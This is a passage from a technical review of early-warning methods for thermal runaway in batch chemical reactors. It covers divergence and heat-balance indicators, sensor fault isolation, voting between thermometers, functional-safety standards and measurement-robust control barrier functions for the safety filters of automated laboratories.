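The 15 s gain is large for a reaction this fast, but the combined signal was very noisy. A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms, or the smoothing that Ampelli and colleagues planned to add, could reduce the gain. They also advise against using the probe in suspensions, emulsions and cloudy solutions. Still, the result shows that a falling temperature is poor evidence that a reaction hasn't started.

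### Derivatives, divergence and a neural network

Molga and Lewak compared the three approaches on the reaction of acetic anhydride with water in a laboratory calorimeter. Three of the five runs they describe ran away. The derivative test detected a runaway at the very beginning of one batch run. They tested divergence and the neural network on a different run, in which a pump added the water over 1,918 s and the temperature peaked at about 2,300 s.

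The divergence alarm came at 1,000 s, 1,300 s before the peak, and the network's alarm came at about 2,000 s, about 300 s before the peak. At 1,000 s, about half the water was still in the feed tank, and a filter that controls the pump could have kept it out of the reactor by stopping the pump. By 2,000 s the pump had finished, so stopping it would have had no effect.

The network warned late partly because its measure of danger was how far the reactor would be above a target temperature, the temperature expected if reagent reacted as fast as it entered. It predicted this excess from recent values of the reactor, coolant and feed temperatures and of the dosing rate. The predictions covered only the next three steps, or 30 to 150 s, so the network could not warn of a problem long before the reactor crossed the target. A network trained to predict the accumulation of unreacted reagent might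 have done better.

Molga and Lewak conclude that divergence was the most efficient of the three methods. That is fair when comparing divergence with the network on this run, but they show the derivative test on a different run, so its warning time isn't comparable. They also say that the derivative and divergence tests very often give false alarms on real equipment, but they report no false-alarm rate for any method.

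### Noise at industrial scale, and a simpler test

Maestri, Omodeo Salè and Rota (2021) write in *Early warning monitoring of exothermic batch reactions* that the same problem has limited the use of divergence in industry. They cite *AWARE*, an HSE report on AWARD's own detector, for the claim that measurement noise caused false alarms at industrial scale. This conflicts with the project's account of its factory trials, though the two may concern different versions of the algorithm or different settings.

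Maestri and colleagues propose a heat balance instead. Their indicator, Ψ, is the percentage of the reaction heat that the coolant removes:

Ψ = 100 × heat removed / (heat removed + C × dT/dt)

A value of 100 means that the coolant removes all the heat. Below 50, more of the heat warms the contents than leaves the vessel. The software then uses the total heat released to calculate how much reagent remains, as in the coolant balance of Maestri and Rota. From the remaining reagent, it calculates the highest temperature the contents could reach without cooling. It raises an alarm only if that temperature also exceeds the permitted maximum.

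Like that balance, the method needs no reaction rate, and it uses only the slope of the temperature, not the acceleration. Ten seconds after the stirrer restarts in the example reactor, Ψ is about 5%, and the remaining reagent could heat the contents to about 80 °C. The reactor meets both conditions at 55 °C, when the acceleration is still too small to distinguish from noise.

The second condition matters in normal operation too. With a ten-reading window, noise in the slope is equivalent to 11 W, and the fast reactor's normal heat release is only 16.7 W. Noise alone would push Ψ below 50 in about one reading in sixteen. The fast reactor could reach only 51 °C, so the software would ignore those readings. In the slow reactor, which could reach 71.6 °C, the same noise would cause false alarms, so the filter would need a longer window.

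Maestri and colleagues tested the method on a 20 m³ reactor making a polymer of acrylic acid. They chose a solvent that would not boil even if the cooling removed no heat, so they could let the abnormal batches run. In the normal batch, the temperature peaked near 50 °C and Ψ rose smoothly towards 100. Of the three abnormal batches, one had triple the catalyst, one had 25% more monomer, and one had its coolant left at 40 °C when it should have dropped to 30 °C. All three peaked close to or above the 80 °C maximum, and Ψ fell below 50 before each peak. The temperature always took at least ten minutes to peak after the reaction started.

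The method detected three upsets and raised no alarm in one normal batch, which is encouraging but not enough to establish a false-alarm rate. The team also used the average of two thermometers, which was accurate to about 0.05 °C, and began calculating Ψ only after the temperature had clearly risen.

Maestri and colleagues describe their threshold of 50 as arbitrary. It comes from a typical activation energy (which sets how steeply the rate rises with temperature) and a 5 K difference between contents and coolant. The same formula gives about 100 for a 10 K difference and 23 for the example reactor's normal 3.3 K, so a laboratory should calculate a threshold for its own conditions. They warn that the method is unsuitable when the peak follows too soon after the start for anyone to act.

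### Stability criteria that use a reaction model

Kähm and Vassiliadis simulated 15 batch reactions and found that the divergence could be positive while the reactor was still under control. At the true boundary of stability it was about 0.003 per second, not zero. They attribute this to batch reactions never being at steady state. A controller that kept the divergence below zero cooled the reactors unnecessarily.

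Their alternative subtracts an estimate of the divergence expected at the boundary. The estimate changes with four quantities that describe the potential temperature rise, the reaction speed, its sensitivity to temperature and the cooling capacity. The corrected value changed sign close to the point where each simulated reactor became unstable.

This describes stability better, but the calculation needs the reaction kinetics, and the team fitted its coefficients to the same 15 reactions. At the boundary, the corrected value was around 10⁻⁸ per second, roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the divergence, so small errors in temperature or reaction rate could easily reverse its sign. The simulations had no sensor noise. The corrected value suits a controller with a good reaction model better than an independent alarm.

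### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate safe states from dangerous ones. In *Identification of dangerous states in chemical batch reactors using neutral networks*, Hessel, Schmitt and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated and laboratory data for the reaction of acetic anhydride with methanol. They report that the approach worked for this process, but this does not show how such a network would respond to a reaction absent from its training data.

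Recent work covers a wider range of reactors, but doesn't necessarily use live temperature trends. Misicko, Herrero and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors*, trained several kinds of classifier on batch and tubular reactors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate and missed the fewest runaways. Its inputs describe a planned experiment, and include the potential temperature rise and the ratio of reaction speed to cooling. A filter could use it to screen a recipe before the pump starts, but not to detect a fault during the run, such as a stopped stirrer.

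The training data also limit the classifier. Real runaway data are scarce, so the team generated 5,000 synthetic cases for each reactor type and labelled them with older runaway criteria. A classifier trained this way learns to quickly reproduce the results of those criteria, including their errors.

*A benchmark of industrial polymerization process for thermal runaway process monitoring* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides an open simulation of a polymerisation reactor for studying live monitoring. The simulation includes five types of fault that can lead to runaway, including a sensor fault and an actuator fault. The published data contain 20 normal batches and 10 batches for each fault. Researchers can use them to compare detectors on the same events, but 20 normal batches are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A detector that gave a false alarm in one normal batch out of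 ten, on average, would still have a 12% chance of giving none in all 20.

Misicko and colleagues note that most machine learning research on thermal runaway has focused on batteries. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (July 2026), for example, defines the onset of runaway as a surface temperature of 150 °C or a rise of 3 °C per second. Both values are far too high for the example reactor, which would exceed its limit without ever warming as fast as 1 °C per second.

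### What carries over to small automated reactors

Small vessels lose more heat per litre, so a reaction must be faster to run away in them. The example reactor's threshold of 72 W is about 120 W per litre if the contents fill 0.6 L. A vessel of the same shape with a thousand times the volume has a tenth of the wall area per litre, so its threshold would be about 12 W per litre. An uneventful laboratory run is therefore not evidence that the reaction is safe at a larger scale.

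Runaways in small vessels, when they do occur, leave less time to respond. AWARD's detector gave warning ten minutes earlier than a slope alarm in the 2,500-litre reactor and one minute earlier in the 2-litre calorimeter, although the reactions also differed. Ampelli and Maschio found that their alarm thresholds depended mainly on reactor size, so a laboratory that swaps vessels would need settings for each one. It could find them safely by heating and cooling a solvent in each vessel, which would also show how often ordinary operations trigger the alarm.

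An automated laboratory has an advantage over the factories in these trials because its safety filter can receive every command to the heater, cooler and pump. AWARD's early algorithm had no record of when an operator opened a valve. The filter can calculate the temperature change each command should cause, subtract it from the measured change, and apply the trend test to the remainder. That should remove many false alarms without the delay of heavier smoothing, provided the equipment carried out the logged commands.

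Tests that need no reaction rate are the natural choice for chemistry with no previous record. The derivative and divergence tests require only temperatures. The second check of Maestri and colleagues requires a heat of reaction, for which a filter could use a cautious upper estimate. The trials mostly used well-studied hydrolyses, esterifications and polymerisations, so how these tests perform on unfamiliar mixtures is unknown.

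## How can a filter tell a failed sensor from a dangerous reaction?

Trend alarms treat the thermometer's reading as the liquid's temperature, so a loose wire that makes the reading climb can trigger the same alarm as a runaway reaction. The opposite mistake is worse, because a filter that classifies a real exotherm as a wiring fault will keep the pump running. To tell a fault from an exotherm, the filter has to compare the reading with physical limits on how fast the contents can warm, with other sensors, or with a model of the reaction.

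### A jump of eight degrees

Suppose the reading in the example reactor jumps from 50 °C to 58 °C in one second. Warming the contents that fast would take 8 kW. Even if the whole 0.5 mol dose were in the vessel and reacting at the fast reactor's rate, it would release only about 830 W at first and warm the contents by 0.8 K/s. The probe's lag is further evidence of a fault. If its time constant is 20 s, the reading could rise by 8 K in one second only if the liquid suddenly became about 160 K hotter. With a time constant of 1 s, a 13 K jump would be enough, so a slow probe makes electrical faults easier to recognise.

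Heat capacity also limits how much the reaction can raise the temperature. A real rise of 8 K takes at least 8 kJ, the heat released by 0.08 mol of reagent. Five minutes into the dose, the pump has delivered only 0.05 mol, so the intended reaction could not have caused the rise. Forty minutes into the dose, the reaction could have caused it if enough reagent had accumulated.

Both limits assume the intended reaction and a well-mixed vessel. A pocket of concentrated reagent around the probe has a much smaller heat capacity than the full contents, so it can heat up faster, and an unexpected decomposition can release more heat than the model allows. A reading that breaks these limits therefore can't be an accurate measurement of the intended reaction in a well-mixed vessel, but it doesn't prove that the reactor is safe.

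A slower rise is harder to interpret. If the reading climbs by 8 K over 15 s, the cause could be a deteriorating connection or the 0.3 mol of accumulated reagent that reacts when the stirrer restarts. Two other measurements can help:

- **Coolant.** Contents that are really 8 K hotter send 40 W more through the wall. That warms coolant flowing at 2 g/s by an extra 4.8 K, but coolant at 20 g/s by only 0.5 K.
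- **Pressure.** In a sealed vessel with a solvent as volatile as water, vapour pressure rises by nearly 6 kPa between 50 and 58 °C. In a vented vessel, the pressure hardly changes.

The jacket temperature alone is poor evidence, because the controller cools the jacket whether the measured rise is real or false. Heat flows into the coolant in both cases, and the filter has to detect the 40 W difference between them. The heat also needs time to cross the wall and reach the coolant outlet. In the restart case, the contents pass 70 °C about 20 s after they reach 58 °C, so the coolant evidence may arrive too late. A filter that can stop the feed with little disruption need not wait for that evidence.

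### A second opinion from a sensor or a model

If two identical thermometers in the same place disagree, at least one is faulty, but the filter can't tell which. With three, it can usually identify the odd one out. Agreement between different kinds of sensors is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to fail in the same way. For example, a thermocouple and a resistance thermometer age differently, and a pressure gauge relies on another physical effect.

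Working thermometers in different places can give different readings because the temperatures there differ. The Iwakuni reactor had three thermometers beside its cooling coils and two in the hot liquid above. A majority vote of all five would have accepted the readings from the three near the coils and rejected those from the two that showed the danger. A filter should therefore take a majority vote only among sensors that measure the same spot, and apply an upper temperature limit to the hottest spot.

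Analytical redundancy uses a model in place of an extra sensor. The filter predicts a thermometer's reading from the other sensors and the command log, then checks the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings. This requires no new hardware, but an error in the model can also produce a residual.

*Observer-Based Sensors Fault Detection and Isolation for Chemical Batch Reactors* (Pierri and Caccavale, 2008) uses two observers, a type of state estimator. The residuals, or differences between measured and estimated values, identify the faulty sensor, and the software replaces its reading with a corrected value. The reaction's heat release doesn't have to be known in advance, because a neural network learns it during the batch. This helps with unfamiliar chemistry, but a slow sensor drift could also cause the network to adjust its heat-release estimate as if the reaction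 had changed.

A related design by Caccavale, Pierri and colleagues, described in *An Integrated Approach to Fault Diagnosis for a Class of Chemical Batch Processes*, combines duplicate thermometers with a model. It first identifies the faulty temperature sensor, then passes only the healthy readings to a further set of observers that look for faults in the equipment and the reaction. This order makes sense because a bad thermometer could otherwise look like a process fault. Both designs have been tested only in simulation, so the results don't show how often either would misidentify the faulty component on a real reactor.

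### What a pattern of residuals can identify

A single residual shows that something is wrong, and a set of residuals can help identify the cause. Suppose the example reactor runs the fast reaction at a steady 50 °C and has two thermometers in the liquid, only one of which the controller uses. The filter makes three comparisons:

- the control thermometer against the second thermometer
- the heat flow calculated from the wall coefficient against the coolant balance
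- the coolant balance against the 16.7 W expected if reagent reacts as fast as the pump adds it

The table gives the residuals after the controller has settled.

| Fault | Control − second thermometer | Wall − coolant | Coolant − expected | Confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control thermometer reads 2 K low | −2 K | −10 W | 0 | – |
| Second thermometer reads 2 K low | +2 K | 0 | 0 | – |
| Both read 2 K low | 0 | −10 W | 0 | Jacket thermometer 2 K high |
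| Jacket thermometer reads 2 K high | 0 | −10 W | 0 | Both reactor thermometers 2 K low |
| Wall fouled, from 5 to 4 W/K | 0 | +4.2 W | 0 | Jacket thermometer 0.8 K low |
| Coolant flow meter reads 20% high | 0 | −3.3 W | +3.3 W | – |
| Reaction slows to 10 W | 0 | 0 | −6.7 W | Pump delivers 40% too little |
| Pump delivers 40% too little | 0 | 0 | −6.7 W | Reaction slows to 10 W |

The faults in each confused pair call for different responses. If both reactor thermometers read 2 K low, the contents are overheated, whereas a jacket thermometer that reads high means nothing is wrong with the reaction. Reagent accumulates at 4 mmol per minute if the reaction has slowed, but an under-delivering pump causes no extra accumulation.

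Another measurement or a small change in operation would distinguish between the two explanations in each pair. A jacket thermometer is probably wrong if it reads higher than the coolant temperature at both the jacket's inlet and outlet. Pausing the pump distinguishes a fouled wall from a biased jacket thermometer, because the residual from fouling fades with the heat flow, while the residual from a bias remains. Weighing the reagent bottle distinguishes a slow reaction from a weak pump. For a reagent with a molar mass of 100 g/mol, the bottle should lose 1 g per minute, but with the weak pump it would lose only 0.6 g per minute.

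The table also depends on an accurate coolant balance. With coolant flowing at 20 g/s, the 0.05 K error considered earlier equals about 4 W, which is enough to hide the fouled wall or the faulty flow meter.

*Data-Driven Fault Isolation in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) treats telling faults apart as a classification problem for linear systems with sensor and actuator faults, and examines which properties of a system make two faults distinguishable. The method learns from data instead of a hand-built model. That could help a laboratory that lacks a good reactor model, but data can't separate two faults that affect every reading identically.

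Any list of faults is also incomplete. A stopped stirrer, for example, can make the two reactor thermometers disagree even though both are accurate. A program that always picks the closest row of the table would wrongly report a fault in one of the thermometers. *A combined diagnosis system design using model-based and data-driven methods* describes a system that combines residuals with trained classifiers, handles several faults at once, and indicates when an unknown fault is likely instead of forcing a match. This helps a safety filter because it prevents the software from treating a real hazard as a familiar sensor fault.

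### Detecting a fault in peroxyformic acid production

In *Fault Detection in the Green Chemical Process*, Dakkoune, Hassimi and colleagues (2018) tested how well a single temperature reading can reveal a process fault. They simulated a 1.2-litre batch, starting at 70 °C, in which formic acid and hydrogen peroxide form peroxyformic acid. Both the product and hydrogen peroxide can decompose, releasing much more heat than the intended reaction. The simulated faults were a wrong initial amount of either reactant and contamination with copper, which makes hydrogen peroxide decompose faster.

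The team counted a batch as faulty if its temperature would reach 80 °C. They used the reaction model to find the largest acceptable error of each kind, such as 2.66 mol/L of formic acid instead of the intended 2.5, and calculated the temperature curve each error would produce. The alarm threshold at any moment was the lowest of these curves, but always at least a small tolerance above the normal curve. The software averaged ten readings at a time and raised an alarm only after several consecutive averages were above the threshold.

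In 100 simulated runs with random conditions, a larger tolerance reduced false alarms but missed more faults and delayed detection. The team judged a tolerance of 0.05 K and ten consecutive results the best compromise. With these settings, the average detection delay was 86 s, while the reaction took about 30 minutes to reach its highest temperature, which leaves time to add solvent or increase the cooling. Their false-alarm rate is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal batches that caused one, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would interrupt a laboratory's work.

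These results show that early detection is possible when the reaction model and the thermometer are both accurate. The simulated thermometer had random noise of up to 0.1 K but no bias. If a real thermometer read 0.2 K high, its readings would exceed the threshold near the start of every batch, and if it read 0.2 K low, the alarm would be delayed. The example reactor's thermometer is allowed an error of 0.8 K between six-monthly calibrations, so it would not be accurate enough. Kouhili and colleagues have compared a model of this reaction with a real batch, but Dakkoune and colleagues tested detection only in simulation.

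The method also detects a deviation without identifying its cause. An excess of formic acid, a trace of copper and a thermometer that reads high all raise the same number above the same threshold. Dakkoune and colleagues left experiments and a way to identify the cause for later work, so the 2018 results don't include classification accuracy. With only one thermometer, a classifier would have to rely on how the deviation develops over time.

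Gas measurements would add independent evidence, because a faulty thermometer produces no gas. Each mole of peroxide that decomposes releases half a mole of oxygen and about 93 kJ. If that reaction warmed the 1.2-litre batch by 1 K, it would also produce over half a litre of oxygen. Peroxyformic acid decomposes mainly to carbon dioxide and water, so the composition of the gas could help distinguish copper contamination from a wrong charge. GREAH (2025), a laboratory in Le Havre that took part in the 2018 work, notes in a project description that runaway criteria usually leave out pressure and gas composition, and proposes to include both.

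### How feedback hides a biased thermometer

When the jacket temperature is held constant, a deviation in the reading stays visible, but a temperature controller removes it, as in the earlier case of the thermometer that read 5 K low. If such a bias appears suddenly, a filter that compares the reading with the setpoint has only a few minutes to detect it before the controller brings the reading back to 50 °C. If the bias grows slowly over months, the reading never leaves the setpoint.

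The error reappears in the jacket temperature, where it can look like a change in the reaction. Suppose the jacket settles at 48.7 °C instead of the usual 46.7 °C. The thermometer may be reading 2 K low, with the contents at 52 °C. Or the thermometer may be correct and the reaction may have slowed from 16.7 W to 6.7 W, so that reagent is accumulating at 6 mmol per minute. Cooling the contents would correct the first problem but worsen the second, because it would slow the reaction further. The coolant balance distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 16.7 W in the first and falls to 6.7 W in the second. A second thermometer outside the control loop also distinguishes them, because in the first case it still reads 52 °C after the controller has brought the faulty reading back to 50 °C.

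Good overall results don't prove that the sensors are accurate either. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide sensors and compared each decision with that of an ideal controller that had the true values. With normal drift, the two differed in 2.6% of decisions. With eight times as much drift, they differed in 7.0%, but air quality, energy use and comfort changed so little that someone monitoring only those would not have noticed the drift.

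The building test simulated drift but not a constant bias, which Saad Saoud expects to be more damaging. The drift was as likely to go up as down, so unnecessary and missed interventions were fairly balanced. Room air also responds slowly, which smooths out short mistakes, whereas an exotherm can pass a limit within seconds.

### Voting between sensors

If a filter has several thermometers in the same place, it needs a rule for combining them. With one-out-of-two voting, it trips (stops the feed or shuts down) when either thermometer exceeds the limit. With two-out-of-three voting, it trips when at least two do.

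Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of failing dangerously, so that it reads below the limit when the contents are above it. If failures are independent, one-out-of-two voting fails only when both thermometers do, with a probability of 0.01², or 0.01%. Two-out-of-three voting fails when any two or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Failures are seldom fully independent. Technicians may calibrate all three thermometers against the same faulty reference, or a program that reads all three may hang. If a tenth of each thermometer's failures have a shared cause, there is a 0.1% chance that all three fail together. Each thermometer's chance of failing independently falls to 0.9%, which adds about a 0.02% chance that at least two fail at once. The total is about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure.

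The same arithmetic applies to false trips. Suppose each thermometer also has a 1% chance per run of developing a fault that makes it read above the limit for the rest of the run, even while the process is safe.

| Arrangement | Missed danger, independent | Missed danger, a tenth shared | False trip, independent | False trip, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
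| One out of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

When thermometers can fail from a shared cause, the two voting rules protect almost equally well, but one-out-of-two voting causes far more false trips. A laboratory running ten reactions a day would have a false trip about every five days with one-out-of-two voting and about every 80 days with two-out-of-three. The third thermometer therefore mainly reduces interruptions. Adding more thermometers of the same kind would barely improve safety, because the 0.1% chance of a shared failure would remain. Separate calibration references, wiring and software, or a different type of sensor, would reduce that chance.

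Voting can also fail after the filter excludes a faulty thermometer. If the rule still requires two high readings, a failure of either remaining thermometer prevents a trip, and the chance of missing a danger rises to about 1.9%, which is higher than with one thermometer. Switching to one-out-of-two voting until someone replaces the faulty thermometer avoids this but causes more false trips.

### Separating protection from control

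When the controller and the safety filter share a thermometer, a falsely low reading can both cause overheating and hide it from the filter. Process plants address this with a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for these systems.

*Functional safety* (2003) is the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical version of the standard's first edition. It does not allow a protective device to also serve ordinary control if the device's failure would upset the process in a way that requires protection, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. It lists sensors and valves as devices that designers often consider sharing. It also requires designers to assess whether layers of protection are independent, diverse and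 physically separate, and whether one cause could disable several of them.

Two other requirements in that edition are directly relevant to laboratory filters. Designers may not assume that an ordinary control system makes an accident ten or more times less likely unless they build it to the standard. This limit would probably apply to a filter that runs as one more program on the laboratory's control computer. Also, if a continuously operating safety function depends entirely on one subsystem, the system must detect a dangerous fault in that subsystem and respond before the hazard develops. In the example reactor, the hazard would take 36 s to develop after the stirrer restarts.

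*Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, says that separation between control and safety systems must cover field sensors, wiring, logic and final devices such as valves. Separation prevents shared failures, lets staff change the control system without disturbing the protection, simplifies testing and improves cybersecurity. The guide notes that control systems change far more often than safety systems. The case for separation is even stronger in a self-driving laboratory, where software may change the procedure for every run.

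How far the standard applies to research is less clear. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the second edition of IEC 61511 with its first amendment, lists chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas among its examples of process industries. Its scope doesn't mention research laboratories, and national or local regulations take precedence over it. It also doesn't apply to protection below its lowest reliability level. It refers developers who use general-purpose programming languages to the related standard IEC 61508-3, so even in a factory, a safety filter written in Python would need more than IEC 61511.

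The standard also starts from a hazard assessment of a defined process, while an automated laboratory may run a new reaction every day. A laboratory could still adopt the separation rule cheaply by wiring a second thermometer to its own relay, which would cut power to the heater and the pump. The relay would protect against overheating even if the main software failed, but not against accumulation of unreacted reagent. To detect accumulation, the filter would need independent evidence of how much reagent has entered and how much has reacted.

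## How much margin should uncertainty add to a safety limit?

Any estimate of the reagent in the vessel can be wrong, and the filter has to subtract the possible error from the dose it permits. Suppose the example reactor's thermometer reads 50 °C, and the filter allows 2 K for bias and 1 K for lag. The state estimator puts the heat held in unreacted reagent at 4 kJ, with an error of up to 8 kJ, about what a wrong wall coefficient can cause. In this reactor, 1 kJ warms the contents by 1 K. If every error is as large as possible and in the dangerous direction, a cooling failure could take the contents to

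50 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 65 °C

With the uncertainty margin included, the estimated temperature is 5 K below the 70 °C limit, which leaves room for 0.05 mol more reagent, or five minutes of dosing. Without it, the same estimates give 54 °C and would allow 0.16 mol, or 16 minutes.

The errors will rarely all reach their limits together. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual way to combine independent errors, gives 8.3 K instead of 11 K and would allow 0.077 mol. But this gives a likely range rather than a limit, and these errors aren't fully independent, because the same thermometer supplies both the temperature and part of the heat balance.

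The pump log gives a second limit, since the vessel can't contain more reagent than the pump has delivered. The filter could therefore allow the first 0.17 mol without evidence of a reaction, because that amount would heat the contents from 53 °C to 70 °C at worst. It needs evidence of a reaction only for the other 0.33 mol.

How much the margin slows the dose depends on the reaction. The fast version of the reactor never contains more than 0.01 mol of unreacted reagent, so the margin doesn't slow it. In the slow version, a filter with no uncertainty would hold the unreacted reagent at 0.2 mol, and the dose would take about 53 minutes instead of 50. With these allowances, the filter has to hold the estimate at 0.09 mol, and the dose takes about two hours.

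### Slowing the pump before the limit

A control barrier function also tells the filter how fast it may dose as the limit approaches. For the example reactor, a suitable function is the headroom, the gap between the limit and the highest temperature a cooling failure could cause:

h = 70 − T − 100 × n

where n is the unreacted reagent in moles. The reaction itself doesn't change h, because it only turns stored heat into a higher temperature. Cooling raises h and dosing lowers it. In kelvin per minute, with the dosing rate F in mmol per minute,

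dh/dt = 0.3 × (T − Tⱼ) − 0.1 × F

The barrier condition limits how fast the headroom may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

With α = 0.1 per minute, the headroom may lose at most a tenth of its present value each minute, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Substituting the heat balance gives a rule for the pump:

F ≤ 3 × (T − Tⱼ) + h

The filter passes any planned rate below this value and reduces a higher one to it.

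The guarantee holds only if the true state satisfies the condition at every moment, but the filter can check only the estimate. Suppose the reaction has stalled and the filter's rule leaves out cooling, so the rule is F ≤ h. The estimated headroom is 16 K, so the filter allows the planned 10 mmol per minute, but the true headroom is the worst-case 5 K. Five minutes later the true headroom is zero, while the estimate is 11 K and the rule still permits the full rate. The filter slows the pump only when the estimate falls below 10 K. As the estimate approaches zero, every check still passes, but the true headroom approaches −11 K, and a cooling failure would then take the contents to 81 °C.

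### Tightening the condition

The simplest repair requires the estimate to satisfy the condition with enough to spare for the error. In general form, the condition is

a(x) + b(x) × u + α × h(x) ≥ 0

where x is the true state, u the command, a(x) the rate at which h changes without the command, and b(x) the effect of each unit of command. The filter has only an estimate x̂, which lies within a distance ε of x. If L is the steepest slope of a term, that term can differ between x̂ and x by at most L × ε. The true state therefore satisfies the condition whenever the estimate satisfies

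a(x̂) + b(x̂) × u + α × h(x̂) ≥ ε × (Lₐ + Lₕ + L_b × |u|)

where Lₕ is the slope of α × h. The last term grows with the size of the command, because a large command magnifies any mistake about its effect.

In the stalled reactor, b is constant, so only the 11 K error in the headroom matters, and the rule becomes F ≤ 16 − 11 = 5 mmol per minute. The pump slows as the estimated headroom approaches 11 K, where the true headroom could be as low as zero.

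*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) introduced this tightened condition and tested it on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary filter let the vehicle leave its safe range, but the tightened filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled pictures estimated the position and tilt from camera images. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the filter assumed, so the formal guarantee didn't cover it, although the vehicle stayed safe.

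*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test on hardware. A real Segway was driven at 1 m/s towards a boundary 2 m away, using a camera to estimate its position and allowing for an error of 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the boundary after 6.7 s while its estimated position stayed inside, much as the estimated and true headroom diverge in the reactor. With the tightened filter, both the true and estimated positions stayed inside, but the vehicle has to stop about 0.4 m early even when the camera is accurate.

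The theory lets the command take any value, but a pump can only add reagent, not remove it. Once the estimated headroom in the stalled reactor falls below the error in that estimate, no dosing rate satisfies the condition, not even zero. Dean and colleagues note that practical versions of the filter often include a slack variable, which lets the software break the condition at a penalty when no command satisfies it. Such a filter always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe, so a laboratory filter should raise an alarm whenever it uses the slack.

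### A margin chosen without an error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a robust barrier function that a designer can build without knowing the size of the error. It replaces the right-hand side of the tightened condition with a term that depends on how strongly the command affects safety, such as

γ₁ × |b| + γ₂ × b²

The designer chooses two constants. If the error stays within a first threshold, the system stays in the original safe set. If the error exceeds that threshold but stays within a second, the system stays in an enlarged set. Calculating the thresholds and the enlarged set still requires an error bound.

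In the example reactor, b is the same everywhere, so the added term is a fixed margin. If the designer chose a margin of 5 K and the true error was 11 K, the headroom could fall to −6 K. A cooling failure would then take the contents to 76 °C, compared with 81 °C without the margin. Whether that is acceptable depends on the chemistry. A robot may stray slightly out of its lane without hitting anything, but a mixture that begins to decompose just above 70 °C has no safe enlarged set.

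The method was tested only in simulation. In one simulation, a robot followed a winding path through a corridor that extended one unit to each side of the centre. When the estimation error was 0.1, an ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor. With both constants set to 2, the robot stayed safe but kept so close to the centre that it no longer followed the path. Larger constants can also make the controller overreact to small changes in the estimate, which reduces the estimation error it can tolerate.

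### Checking every possible state

The tightened condition can be more cautious than the error bound requires, because it takes the worst case of each term separately. Suppose the example reactor reads 50 °C with its jacket at 46.7 °C, the estimated headroom is again 16 K, and the temperature reading could be wrong by ±3 K. Without a margin, the rule permits 26 mmol per minute, 10 from the cooling term and 16 from the headroom term. The cooling term would be 9 mmol per minute too high if the contents were 3 K cooler, and the headroom term would be 11 too high if they were 3 K warmer and held 8 kJ more. Subtracting both errors leaves 6 mmol per minute, so the filter would slow a normal dose even though the contents can't be both cooler and warmer than the reading.

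But the contents can't be both cooler and warmer than the reading. If the filter instead applies the whole rule to each possible state, the most restrictive state, with contents at 47 °C and 12 kJ of unreacted heat, permits 12 mmol per minute, so the planned 10 mmol per minute passes unchanged. The most restrictive state isn't the hottest one, because cooler contents lose less heat to the jacket.

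*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares these two approaches for robots that avoid obstacles. Filters that evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. Filters that need one action to be safe for every possible state can become too cautious when the robot doesn't know which side of an obstacle it is on, since steering left suits some states and steering right suits others.

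Their compromise, from August 2026, assumes the worst case for the terms that don't involve the command but uses the state estimate for the command's effect. After the software chooses a command, a further calculation can certify that the command is safe for every possible state. The compromise loses nothing in the example reactor, because each mole of reagent brings 100 kJ whatever the state. That would change if the reagent's concentration were uncertain.

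Rober and colleagues then trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. They trained it to reproduce the calculated margin, then adjusted it on simulated runs so that it reduced the margin where the robot had room to spare. The network was faster and less conservative than the calculation, and it avoided collisions in simulations of a simple moving vehicle and a quadrotor. It also guided a real four-legged robot through an obstacle field where an ordinary filter caused a collision. But it has no formal guarantee, and its final training used only constant errors within an assumed range. For the reactor, a few lines of arithmetic give the worst state exactly, so a learned margin would give up the guarantee for little benefit.

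### Keeping a fallback available

A filter can avoid running out of safe commands if it always keeps a tested fallback within reach. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, published in April, extend this idea to systems that have only an estimate of their state. For a reactor, the fallback might be to stop the pump and cool the jacket fully. Before passing a command, the filter would

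1. predict the path the fallback would take from the estimated state;
2. surround that path with a band wide enough to contain the true one;
3. check that the whole band stays within the limits and ends in a region where the fallback can hold the reactor safely.

If no command passes, the filter runs the fallback. The method guarantees that a safe command within the equipment's limits always exists if the system starts in a state that passes these checks.

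The simulations covered a simple moving mass and a rotating spacecraft. The spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second, starting from an estimate that could be wrong by 0.02. A standard backup filter, which treated the estimate as the true state, let the spacecraft exceed the limit, while the new filter kept it within the limit.

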